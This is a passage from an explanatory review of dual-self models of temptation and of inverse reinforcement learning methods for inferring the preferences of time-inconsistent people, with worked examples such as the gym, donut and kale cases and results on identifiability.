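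Commitment can also show whether resisting temptation has a cost of its own. Séverine Toussaert (2018) had people do a tedious task during which they could read a story. Beforehand, they ranked three situations: no story, the story, and a choice between the two. Between a quarter and a third of them ranked no story first, the choice second and the story last, which indicates self-control in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. Toussaert then assigned the situations partly by chance, so some people who had ranked no story first faced the temptation anyway. Nearly all of them resisted it, as they had expected to. A cost of self-control would explain why they wanted to avoid a choice that would not have changed what they did, whereas a game between selves can't. However, some of them may just have wanted to avoid a distraction.

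*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) examines why people who say they value their privacy give away personal data for little in return. In one experiment it cites, almost 90 percent of participants were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90 percent gave their full name and address for a loyalty card. Many researchers have attributed this behavior to present bias. Cofone tested that explanation in an online field experiment that put a price on both a binding commitment and the flexibility to revise a disclosure decision later. Flexibility was more popular, and Cofone concludes that people are mainly responding to uncertainty about what companies will do with their data.

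The conclusion is plausible, since few people can predict what will happen to their address. However, a naive present-biased person wouldn't buy commitment either, so low demand for it does not rule out temptation. The demand for flexibility is better evidence, because naivety alone doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for it.

### What survives of the two selves

The experiments provide good evidence that people's plans conflict with their later choices. People put off work they had agreed to do and change their food orders when the food is in front of them, and these changes run mostly in one direction. Toussaert's results also support the idea that resisting temptation itself lowers utility. The dual-self model and Gul and Pesendorfer's theory both include this effect, but the model of a game between selves does not. Control appears to be a distinct process, since disrupting one part of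 the brain made people less likely to choose later rewards without changing how much they valued them.

Evidence is much weaker for the claims that the brain has two systems with separate values, one for now and one for later, and that a few minutes of effort can drain a store of willpower. The β that researchers estimate from choices about money is a poor guide to self-control, because it is usually close to 1 and partly reflects people's trouble with the calculation. The evidence still does not show whether the cost of self-control is convex.

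The two selves are therefore better supported as a description of certain choices than as parts of the mind. Someone who wants a tempting option removed, even though she expects to resist it, gives stronger evidence of inner conflict than someone who merely takes an early reward. She has shown an observer what she would choose and that the choice is hard for her. Someone who takes the early reward may be tempted, unsure of the future or content with what she took.

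## Inferring the goals of an agent with two systems

A single choice of an early reward rarely shows whether a person was tempted, but a longer record of her behaviour can reveal more. If she eats cake whenever she passes the bakery but often takes a longer way home that avoids it, a simple love of cake doesn't explain both habits. Computer scientists try to use such records by modelling how a person plans, then searching for the goals that would make her behaviour most likely under that model.

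### Planning, noise and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

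*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a small example about a gym. A person can first buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Once she is a member, she can exercise, which has a reward of −16, or go home. If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one period later, with a reward of 30.

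A rational agent can find the best policy by working backwards. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected value of the next state)

The value of a state is the highest Q available in it. With δ at 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to a member, so buying a membership is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. She buys one and exercises. In problems with many states, a computer can use value iteration, which starts with arbitrary values and applies the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing.

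People don't always take the action with the highest value, so models of choice add noise. The most common rule is softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ). The larger σ is, the more random the choices are. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit, the agent takes the better one 73 percent of the time when σ is 1 and almost always when σ is 0.1.

Economists and computer scientists explain this randomness differently, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields. Economists usually assume that a person always takes her best action but that the observer cannot see some of her reasons, such as a sore knee. Computer scientists often assume that the agent prefers to vary its actions. Both assumptions lead to the same formula, and in both the noise, unlike a bias towards immediate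 pleasure, does not favour any particular kind of reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses planning by inferring a reward function from behaviour. The analyst can do this by maximum likelihood, which starts with guessing the rewards, solving the planning problem for that guess, and using softmax to calculate the probability of each action the agent took. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. The analyst then adjusts the guess to maximise that likelihood. In the simplest case, with σ at 1, someone who takes crisps over salad 73 times in 100 must value the crisps about 1 unit more.

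Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is computationally demanding because every new guess at the rewards requires solving the planning problem again. Analysts often simplify it by treating the discount factor as known. IRL can still work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips, in which researchers estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

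The gym example shows how much the discounting rule matters. Skalse and Abate give a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting. Before buying the membership, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she is a member, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead. A naive person therefore buys a membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy one.

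An exponential discounter with these rewards would never buy a membership and then go home, since that only loses her 1 unit. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting and saw someone do this repeatedly would have to call it noise or conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships.

### Inferring temptation from a route

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed that an algorithm can infer preferences and time inconsistency together. (Evans here is the AI researcher Owain Evans, not the psychologist Jonathan Evans.) They worried about cases such as a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit, where a model might predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

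Two agents, Alice and Beth, walk around a small map to find somewhere to eat. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to her starting point. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop on Alice's path.

In the model, each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed utility that arrives one step later. The agent multiplies a utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly it discounts the future. Suppose that k is 1, that a donut brings 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and that the café brings 2 and then another 2. Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 and the café 4. The table shows what Alice sees as she walks, if the café is three steps further away than the donut shop. (The numbers are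 only illustrative.)

| Steps to the donut shop | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.73 |

Alice prefers the café until she is two steps from the shop. She is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee this change. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the change and stays away from the shop.

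To infer preferences from a route, Evans and colleagues considered many possible agents, which differed in utilities, beliefs, discounting, self-knowledge and level of noise. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each agent given the route. Unlike maximum likelihood, this method assigns a probability to every explanation that fits. Given Alice's route, either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donut shop, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to walk past the shop.

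If a noodle shop along the way is closed, Beth's route has another explanation. She may have been heading for the noodles, found the shop shut and gone on to the café. The algorithm also accounts for this possibility, since it can infer false beliefs.

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of the two routes after watching two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated highest the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. The three most likely explanations for each route were the same for people and the algorithm, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. Temptation seems to be the best explanation for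 a single route only when other evidence supports it.

In the third experiment, an agent went to a donut shop on two trips and to the café on one, by Beth's longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 59 percent that the agent preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points, though the usual 95 percent margin for a yes-or-no answer from 50 people would be nearer 14. With either margin, the judges may have been evenly split. An even split would still be notable, because counting visits would favour the donut shop by two to one.

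In these experiments, the algorithm's inferences about fictional walkers were much like people's. Because no one in the experiments faced a real temptation, the results do not show that the algorithm can recover a real person's preferences. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

### Two systems choose a snack

Alice and Beth each have a single utility function and an unusual way of discounting. Peysakhovich gives his agent two reward functions, one for each system, and a cost of self-control like the one in the dual-self model. His example is a dieter who chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie.

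| | Donut | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to System 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward to System 2 | −1 | 1 |

The dieter maximises System 2's reward minus ψ times the System 1 reward she gives up. The donut has the highest System 1 reward, so eating it requires no self-control, and it is worth −1. Kale is worth 1 − ψ, so she chooses it if ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose that she chooses today but eats the snack tomorrow. Each system discounts the snack at its own rate. Kale is better than the donut by 2δ₂ for System 2, while resisting the donut has a cost of ψδ₁, so she chooses kale if ψ is at most 2δ₂/δ₁. If the snack is n periods away, the limit is

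ψ ≤ 2(δ₂/δ₁)ⁿ

In his later simulations, Peysakhovich sets δ₁ at 0.6, δ₂ at 0.99 and ψ at 5. The table applies these numbers to the snack.

| When she eats the snack | Highest ψ at which she chooses kale | Value of kale if ψ is 5 | Value of the donut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| In one period | 3.3 | −2.01 | −0.99 |
| In two periods | 5.4 | −0.82 | −0.98 |
| In three periods | 9.0 | −0.11 | −0.97 |

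With a ψ of 5, she would choose the donut for today or tomorrow but kale if she had to order two periods ahead. A dieter with a ψ of 3 would need to order only one period ahead to choose kale.

The reversal happens because System 1 discounts the future more steeply than System 2. If the two systems had the same discount factor, the limit would be 2 at every distance, and she would never change her mind. The systems would still disagree about donuts, but an observer would see consistent choices.

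In Fudenberg and Levine's model, both selves enjoy the same things and disagree only about the future. In Peysakhovich's model, System 2 would give the donut a negative reward even if it cared only about today. Peysakhovich sees this as an advantage because it lets the model cover conflicts over risk, generosity and morality as well as delay. It also means that an assistant has to infer what each system likes, not only how patient each one is.

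The model also has implications for commitment. Suppose the dieter will have only a donut for lunch tomorrow unless she pays today to have kale available as well. If ψ is above 2, she would not pay, because she would eat the donut anyway. If ψ is 1.5, she would choose kale and end up with −0.5 instead of −1, so having kale available is worth at most 0.5 to her, even though System 2 values kale 2 units more than the donut. Even arranging for the kale takes some self-control today, because System 1 is better off without it.

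### Planning a route past the donut

Peysakhovich then extended the model from single choices to Markov decision processes. His agent moves around a grid that contains a donut and a kale smoothie, and the episode ends when it reaches either one. If each system acted alone, System 1 would go straight to the donut, and System 2 would take the shortest path to the smoothie.

The cost of self-control now depends on what System 1 expects to happen later. Peysakhovich considers two assumptions. A sophisticated System 1 correctly anticipates the agent's future actions, while a naive one expects to have full control from the next step on. (For Alice and Beth, these words described whether the whole person could predict her own choices. Here they describe System 1 alone.)

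Take the sophisticated case first. Write V₁ and V₂ for the discounted rewards that each system gets from a policy π, and π₁\* for the policy that System 1 would like best. The agent maximises

V₂(π) − ψ[V₁(π₁\*) − V₁(π)]

From any given square, V₁(π₁\*) is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of policy. The agent therefore acts as if it were maximising the compromise objective

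V₂(π) + ψV₁(π)

Ordinary value iteration can't solve this problem, because it stores one value for each state and the two systems discount at different rates. Peysakhovich's version stores two. For every square and action, it calculates Q₁ with System 1's reward and discount factor, and Q₂ with System 2's. It picks the action with the highest Q₂ + ψQ₁ and updates both stored values to match that action. It repeats this for all the squares until the values settle. (One formula later in the paper leaves out ψ, but the compromise objective and the algorithm both include it.)

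The resulting agent takes a path around the donut to the kale. Suppose the direct route passes through a square where the donut is one period away and the kale two. On the compromise objective, the donut is worth 5 × 0.6 − 0.99 = 2.01 there and the kale only 0.98, so the agent would eat the donut. One square earlier, the donut is worth 0.82 and the kale 0.97, so the agent prefers the kale, but it would stop for the donut if it took the direct route. A detour that adds two steps lowers the value of the kale only to 0.95, so the agent takes the detour as long as that route stays more than one period away from the donut.

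Peysakhovich states that each round of the algorithm improves the plan as measured by the compromise objective, as in ordinary value iteration. This doesn't seem to hold on every square at once, because with the same numbers, choosing the donut raises the objective from 0.98 to 2.01 on the nearer square but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.82 on the square before. The algorithm is better described as a search for a plan that the agent will actually follow from each square, as in the game between present and future selves. Fudenberg and Levine could reduce their model to a single maximisation because their short-run self ignored the future, but that reduction no longer works once System 1 looks ahead.

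With a naive System 1, the agent stays much further from the donut. The cost of each action is now

ψ[Q₁(s, best action) − Q₁(s, a)]

where Q₁ assumes that System 1 will control every later step. The agent pays this cost every time it fails to head for the donut, even if it was never going to eat it.

Peysakhovich explains the difference with a game in which the agent can stop or go at two stages and gets a donut only if it goes both times. If ψ is 0.5, the agent would stop at the second stage. A sophisticated System 1 anticipates this, so it gives up nothing more if the agent stops at the first stage. A naive System 1 expects the donut at either stage, so stopping always has a cost. That cost is 0.5 at the second stage but only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at the first, when the donut is further off, so the agent does better by stopping early. On the grid, the agent with a naive System 1 keeps its distance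 for the same reason.

Peysakhovich finds the naive assumption more psychologically plausible but says that experiments are needed to settle the question. Experiments could settle it fairly easily, since the two versions predict different routes.

### What the inference recovers

Peysakhovich next tested whether IRL could recover the two reward functions from behaviour. He simulated agents with a naive System 1 and agents with a sophisticated one, and sampled 50 trajectories that could start on any square except the donut and the kale. The noise was very low (σ = 0.01), so when one action was better by 0.05, an agent took it more than 99 percent of the time.

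He then fitted three models to each dataset by maximum likelihood. One assumed a rational agent with a single reward function, and the other two assumed two systems, with either a naive or a sophisticated System 1. He gave all three models the true discount rates. The table summarises the results, averaged over 16 replicates.

| Model fitted | Data from agents with a naive System 1 | Data from agents with a sophisticated System 1 |
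|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrong: the agent likes donuts | Wrong: the agent likes donuts |
| Two systems, naive | Right: only System 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated | Right order of preferences | Right: only System 1 likes donuts |

The rational model fails because an agent that starts near the donut eats it, which a rational agent would do only if the donut had a positive reward. More data would not help, since Peysakhovich had already supplied plenty. The detours around the donut should suggest that the agent is not rational, because a rational agent has no reason to avoid something it can simply decline. But a model with one reward function cannot represent a donut that the agent both eats and avoids.

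A designer who relied on the rational model would conclude that the agent prefers a donut to nothing, although System 2 gives the donut a reward of −1. An assistant that acted on this conclusion by offering a donut would harm the agent, but only if System 2's reward is the agent's true one, which Peysakhovich assumes. An assistant could also do harm without offering any food. If it treated the detour as a waste of time and guided the agent along the shortest route, the agent would end up with the donut.

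The results were less reassuring when the analyst used the wrong two-system model. The sophisticated model still put the preferences in the right order when System 1 was naive, but the naive model was as misleading as the rational one when System 1 was sophisticated. Peysakhovich doesn't explain this asymmetry. An analyst who knows that a person has two systems can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion by misjudging what System 1 expects. An analyst who was unsure would do better to start with the sophisticated model, although a single small grid is thin evidence for a general rule.

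In both successful cases, Peysakhovich fitted the same model that had generated the data, so the results show only that the method works if its assumptions are true. Real people's discount rates would be unknown, and an error in them could distort the inferred rewards.

The calculations were difficult even for this small problem. Each guess at the rewards required a new plan, and methods that improve a guess in small steps got stuck on poor answers. Peysakhovich instead used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines them to make new ones. Some versions of rational IRL have formulas for improving a guess, but these don't apply to two systems. Economists have another shortcut for rational agents, which Rawat and Rust explain. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an analyst can first estimate how often people take each action, and then doesn't have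 to solve the planning problem again for every guess. A similar method might make two-system models practical for larger problems.

### From simulated agents to people

Peysakhovich's agents also never learn. Both their systems have fixed rewards and plan with a correct model of the grid, although he thinks a real System 1 is probably closer to a model-free learner. This difference could mislead an analyst who assumes fixed rewards and good planning. The guest with the allergy, for example, ate five more bowls of crisps after they had become bad for her, and the analyst would infer that she, or at least her System 1, enjoyed those bowls.

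*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on biased agents, including the study by Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's policy is fixed. It sets out to learn the reward function of someone who is still learning how to act. Learning and temptation pose separate problems, but an assistant that watched a person for months would face both.

It seems that nobody has yet fitted Peysakhovich's model, with its two reward functions, to the behaviour of real people. Some more recent studies come close. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model with limited planning to people's behaviour in two computer tasks. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic. In the other, 47 people drove a car along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake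 other cars.

Kim and colleagues' model has one reward function and several planners, which add up rewards over different numbers of steps and use a learned estimate for the rewards after that. In the driving task, the planning horizons range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another part of the model sets the weight of each planner in each situation. On episodes held back from training, the model's top prediction matched the person's action 65 percent of the time for pedestrians and 72 percent for drivers. A standard IRL model, which assumes no limit on how far ahead people plan, was right 55 and 63 percent of the time.

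Measures based on how far ahead people seemed to plan also correlated with their own reports of anxiety and of motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, so planning depth is more than a convenient way to fit the data. But a person who plans only two steps ahead may still have a single set of goals. Kim and colleagues also inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard model, so the better model of planning improved predictions but did little to change the conclusion about what people wanted. On Peysakhovich's grid, changing the model reversed the conclusion about what the agent wanted. One likely reason for the difference is that the road tasks contain no temptation like the donut on the grid.

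Economists have more experience with real choices that involve present bias. They use dynamic discrete choice models, which Rawat and Rust show are closely related to IRL. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) cites studies that applied these models to decisions about mammograms, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated bed nets. The studies estimate β and δ together with people's preferences, much as Evans and colleagues did for Alice and Beth, but from the behaviour of real people with something at stake. Their models do not give each person two reward functions or a cost of self-control.

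Even the simpler task of separating β from δ is hard with this kind of data. Abbring and colleagues find that one can estimate the product βδ precisely but not each number separately. A person with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95 has the same product as a person with a β of 0.95 and a δ of 0.7, but the first has a self-control problem and the second is mostly impatient. Peysakhovich avoided a similar difficulty by supplying the true discount rates.

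Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for commitment that brings no immediate benefit. They knew of no dynamic choice model that formally used such behaviour to estimate present bias. A detour around a donut shop is this kind of evidence if the observer can rule out other reasons for it, such as a mistaken belief that the noodle shop is open.

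## Whether choices can reveal two sets of preferences

A detour around a donut shop suggests that a person is both drawn to donuts and trying to avoid them. An observer can work out the strength of each motive from her behaviour only if the strengths are identifiable, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one value for each. More data reduce random error, but they can't distinguish between two sets of preferences that would produce exactly the same behaviour.

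### When two systems behave like one

Peysakhovich's agent with a sophisticated System 1 maximises V₂ + ψV₁. Suppose that both systems have the same discount factor δ. A reward t periods away then has the weight δᵗ in both values, so one can add the two rewards period by period:

V₂ + ψV₁ = expected sum of δᵗ(r₂ + ψr₁)

A rational agent with the single reward function r₂ + ψr₁ has the same objective. This follows from Peysakhovich's formula, though he does not draw the conclusion. The table describes three people who would behave identically in every situation.

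| | System 1's reward (donut, kale) | System 2's reward (donut, kale) | ψ | r₂ + ψr₁ (donut, kale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted dieter | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 5 | 4, 1 |
| Person whose systems agree | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 1 | 4, 1 |
| Person with no System 1 rewards | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | any | 4, 1 |

A donut harms the first person and benefits the other two, judged by their System 2 preferences. An assistant could not work out from any record of their behaviour which of the three it was serving.

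The result is the same if System 1 is naive. The agent then incurs a penalty at every step that takes it away from the donut. With equal discount factors, these penalties add up to ψ times the System 1 reward that the agent gives up over the whole route, and the total is the same when System 1 is sophisticated.

### What different discount factors add

If System 2 is more patient than System 1, the observer can learn more by varying the delay. Write A for kale's advantage over the donut to System 2, and B for the donut's advantage to System 1 multiplied by ψ. When the dieter will eat the snack n periods from now, kale's overall advantage is

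Aδ₂ⁿ − Bδ₁ⁿ

Peysakhovich's values are A = 2, B = 5, δ₁ = 0.6 and δ₂ = 0.99. The table adds softmax noise with σ = 1.

| When she eats the snack | Kale's advantage | Chance that she chooses kale |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −3.00 | 5% |
| In 1 period | −1.02 | 27% |
| In 2 periods | 0.16 | 54% |
| In 3 periods | 0.86 | 70% |
| In 10 periods | 1.78 | 86% |

A rational agent with one reward function would favour the same snack at every delay, so the switch rules out such an agent. The exact choice probabilities at four successive delays would determine A, B, δ₁ and δ₂. In practice the estimates would be rough, because small errors in the data make it hard to separate two exponential curves. The calculation also assumes the model is right, but someone with a single reward function and a present bias could show the same switch if the donut's harm came later than its pleasure.

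Even perfect data would leave ψ unknown, because it appears only as part of B. A ψ of 5 with a System 1 reward of 1 for the donut gives the same behaviour as a ψ of 1 with a reward of 5, so the observer can't tell a mild temptation that is hard to resist from a strong one that is easy to resist.

Behaviour also doesn't show which system's preferences are the person's own. Dividing V₂ + ψV₁ by ψ gives V₁ + V₂/ψ, which leads to the same choices. The first formula describes someone who has System 2's preferences and finds it unpleasant to act against System 1's, while the second describes someone who has System 1's preferences and finds it unpleasant to act against System 2's, perhaps because she feels guilty. The consumers Kivetz and Simonson studied, who needed help to indulge themselves, may have been closer to the second description.

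Irrationality can also make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards nearby, so her path doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference only if the observer knows she is an optimist.

### Why behaviour does not determine a reward function

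In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who does not know how the person's mind works. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. If the dieter's true reward function is System 2's, her planner includes System 1, ψ and both discount factors. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has five steps.

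1. Behaviour is the result of applying a planner to a reward function, and the observer sees only the result.
2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. To prove this, take a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. Observation therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
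3. A preference for simple explanations might be expected to exclude such planners. Let the complexity of an explanation be the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair of planner and reward that fits must generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
4. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behaviour. The dieter may want nothing and simply move as she does. She may want only to make the exact moves she makes, or she may hate those moves and always do what she likes least.
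5. A sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were.

A search for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to pick an absurd one. If nothing is assumed about the planner, then whatever an AI system does for the person, her behaviour fits some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

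The third and fourth steps depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct pair was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations have short programs. They offer the fifth step only as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed what people would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to state how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, but those figures are already part of her behaviour. Any extra complexity must come from deciding what she would have paid without the error, and people often disagree about such judgments.

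Part of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the sign of every reward in the correct account of the dieter, and having her planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, gives a new account that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. Choosing the simpler account therefore can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

### Assumptions that make inference possible

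People infer one another's wants all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They don't think their result is a reason to give up on inference, because a few weak assumptions might be enough.

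Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet from another player, Bob. She may want his money and call because the cards make her think she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, an observer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, as long as its variables were named accurately. With a real person, the closest substitute is to measure brain activity, response times and the effects of distraction.

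Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a computer could learn the planner from data, given some modest assumptions. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This does not exclude the reversed account, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards on some tasks or that the person is close to rational.

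They simulated 12 agents on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven reward squares. Some agents were rational. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others looked only a short way ahead or misjudged risks. Half of the 12 chose with softmax noise. A neural network learned to imitate each agent's planning, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that best explained its behaviour. The table gives the share of the maximum possible reward that an ideal planner would obtain by acting on the inferred rewards.

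| What the observer assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The agent is rational apart from softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with rewards known on some tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. For noisy hyperbolic discounters, knowing some of the rewards raised the share of the reward recovered to almost 99 percent, compared with about 76 percent for the model with softmax noise. But the neural network was an imperfect planner. For a rational agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network trained with some known rewards recovered 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of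 learning the biases, at least with the networks they had.

The version with no starting point predicted behaviour best. On new grids, it correctly predicted 71 percent of naive discounters' moves, compared with 62 percent for the version that started from a rational planner. But the rewards inferred by the more accurate version were still almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, so a developer who judged a model of users only by its predictions would have chosen the wrong one.

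All the agents were simulated, and each planned the same way on every grid. Real people probably have different habits and blind spots in different parts of life, so knowing someone's goals at work might not help much in understanding her choice of lunch.

### The right discounting model may not be enough

Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future cannot identify her rewards well enough to tell what she would do if her preferences were consistent over time. The second row of the table extends their gym example to show why, using a new set of rewards that fits the same behaviour.

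| | Buying a membership | Exercising | Later benefits | Best plan with exponential discounting (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |

A naive person who gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t) behaves identically in both cases. At the front desk, buying looks 1 unit better than going home, but once she is a member, going home looks 1 unit better than exercising. With softmax noise, even the probabilities of her choices are the same in both cases. An assistant helping her carry out her long-run plans should encourage her to exercise in the first case but not in the second.

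Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist for naive and sophisticated people, and for resolute people, who stick to the plan they made at the start. In nearly every environment, any reward function has at least one such partner, unless the person's discounting over the first period matches that of the consistent person. This result concerns behaviour in one environment, so offering a membership while the gym was closed could separate the two cases, since only the person with the alternative rewards would tend to buy it. An observer could also assume that nobody enjoys paying for a membership, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

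### How small an error can mislead

The observer's model of the person is probably wrong in some respect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that adding detail to the model by hand or learning it from data can reduce the error, but the paper examines how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the tolerable error can be almost zero. They measured the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies the same way, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated.

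Misjudging the amount of softmax noise does not make the inferred preferences worse on this measure. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where each action leads, the distance is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. These results apply to the standard models of rational and noisily rational agents in almost any environment.

Suppose, for example, that a person's δ is 0.90 and that she takes an option worth 1 unit to her today, with no later effects. An observer who believes that δ is 0.91 could explain her choice by assuming that the option brings a loss of 909 today and a gain of 1,000 tomorrow, because −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1. At her true δ, those rewards would be worth −909 + 900 = −9, and she should refuse the option. If the observer's error were only 0.001, the same kind of explanation would work with rewards about ten times as large.

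Small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can also cause serious errors in the inferred preferences. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two snacks acts much the same whichever one she slightly prefers, so a slightly inaccurate record can reverse the inferred preference. This reversal can count as a large error on Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores the overall size of the rewards, even though it may do her little harm.

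Skalse and Abate stress that they analyze the worst case. A single bad explanation removes the guarantee, even if no sensible algorithm would choose it. Ruling out huge rewards that almost cancel would exclude the example with 909 and 1,000. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, a wrong model sometimes did well. An exact rational planner applied to hyperbolic discounters without noise recovered about 96 percent of the possible reward, because the agents' final destinations usually revealed what they valued. It recovered about 48 percent when the discounters were noisy.

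The proofs therefore show that a model can fit a person's choices well and still infer the wrong preferences, but they do not show how often this will happen in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and error from IRL, except perhaps in very narrow domains. For two-system models, a sensible precaution is to repeat the inference with a range of discount factors and check whether System 2's ranking changes.

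### Choices made in advance and commitment choices

A choice made far enough in advance reveals System 2's ranking if System 1 is less patient. When the dieter chooses ten periods ahead, System 2 contributes 1.81 to the comparison and System 1 only 0.03. Three periods ahead, the figures are 1.94 and 1.08, so temptation still has considerable influence. The observer must also assume that the person's tastes will not change and that she expects to carry out her choice, since ordering kale for next month reveals very little if she does so because she thinks she can swap it later.

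Commitment choices can reveal temptation separately from value. In the clearest case, Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a person's ranking of all possible menus determines both u, an item's value on its own, and v, how tempting it is. (Their zero points and shared unit are arbitrary, and the result excludes some special cases.) The guest in the earlier example values a handful of crisps at 5, the whole bowl at 3, and a choice between them at 4. If she would stop after a handful, the difference between 5 and 4 shows that the bowl is 1 unit more tempting than the handful. If she would empty the bowl, the choice would be worth 3, and the observer would learn only that the bowl is at least 2 units more tempting.

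The theory assumes that a person foresees her temptations correctly and has no other reason to prefer a shorter menu. The experiments on grocery orders and gym contracts suggest that both assumptions can fail. Cofone's privacy experiment put a price on flexibility as well as on commitment. This helps to show whether a person is uncertain about the future, but it does not reveal temptations that she fails to foresee.

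### Cognitive load

If a memory task raises ψ and changes nothing else, people's choices should shift towards whatever System 1 prefers. The direction of the shift reveals System 1's ranking, and the change in B gives the proportional increase in ψ. The absolute level of ψ remains unknown because ψ is still multiplied by the size of System 1's reward.

The assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful, because a distracted person may just choose more randomly. Suppose a dieter's A is 2 and her B is 1.5. With σ at 1, she chooses kale 62 percent of the time. A memory task that doubles ψ would lower this to 27 percent, while one that doubles σ instead would lower it to 56 percent.

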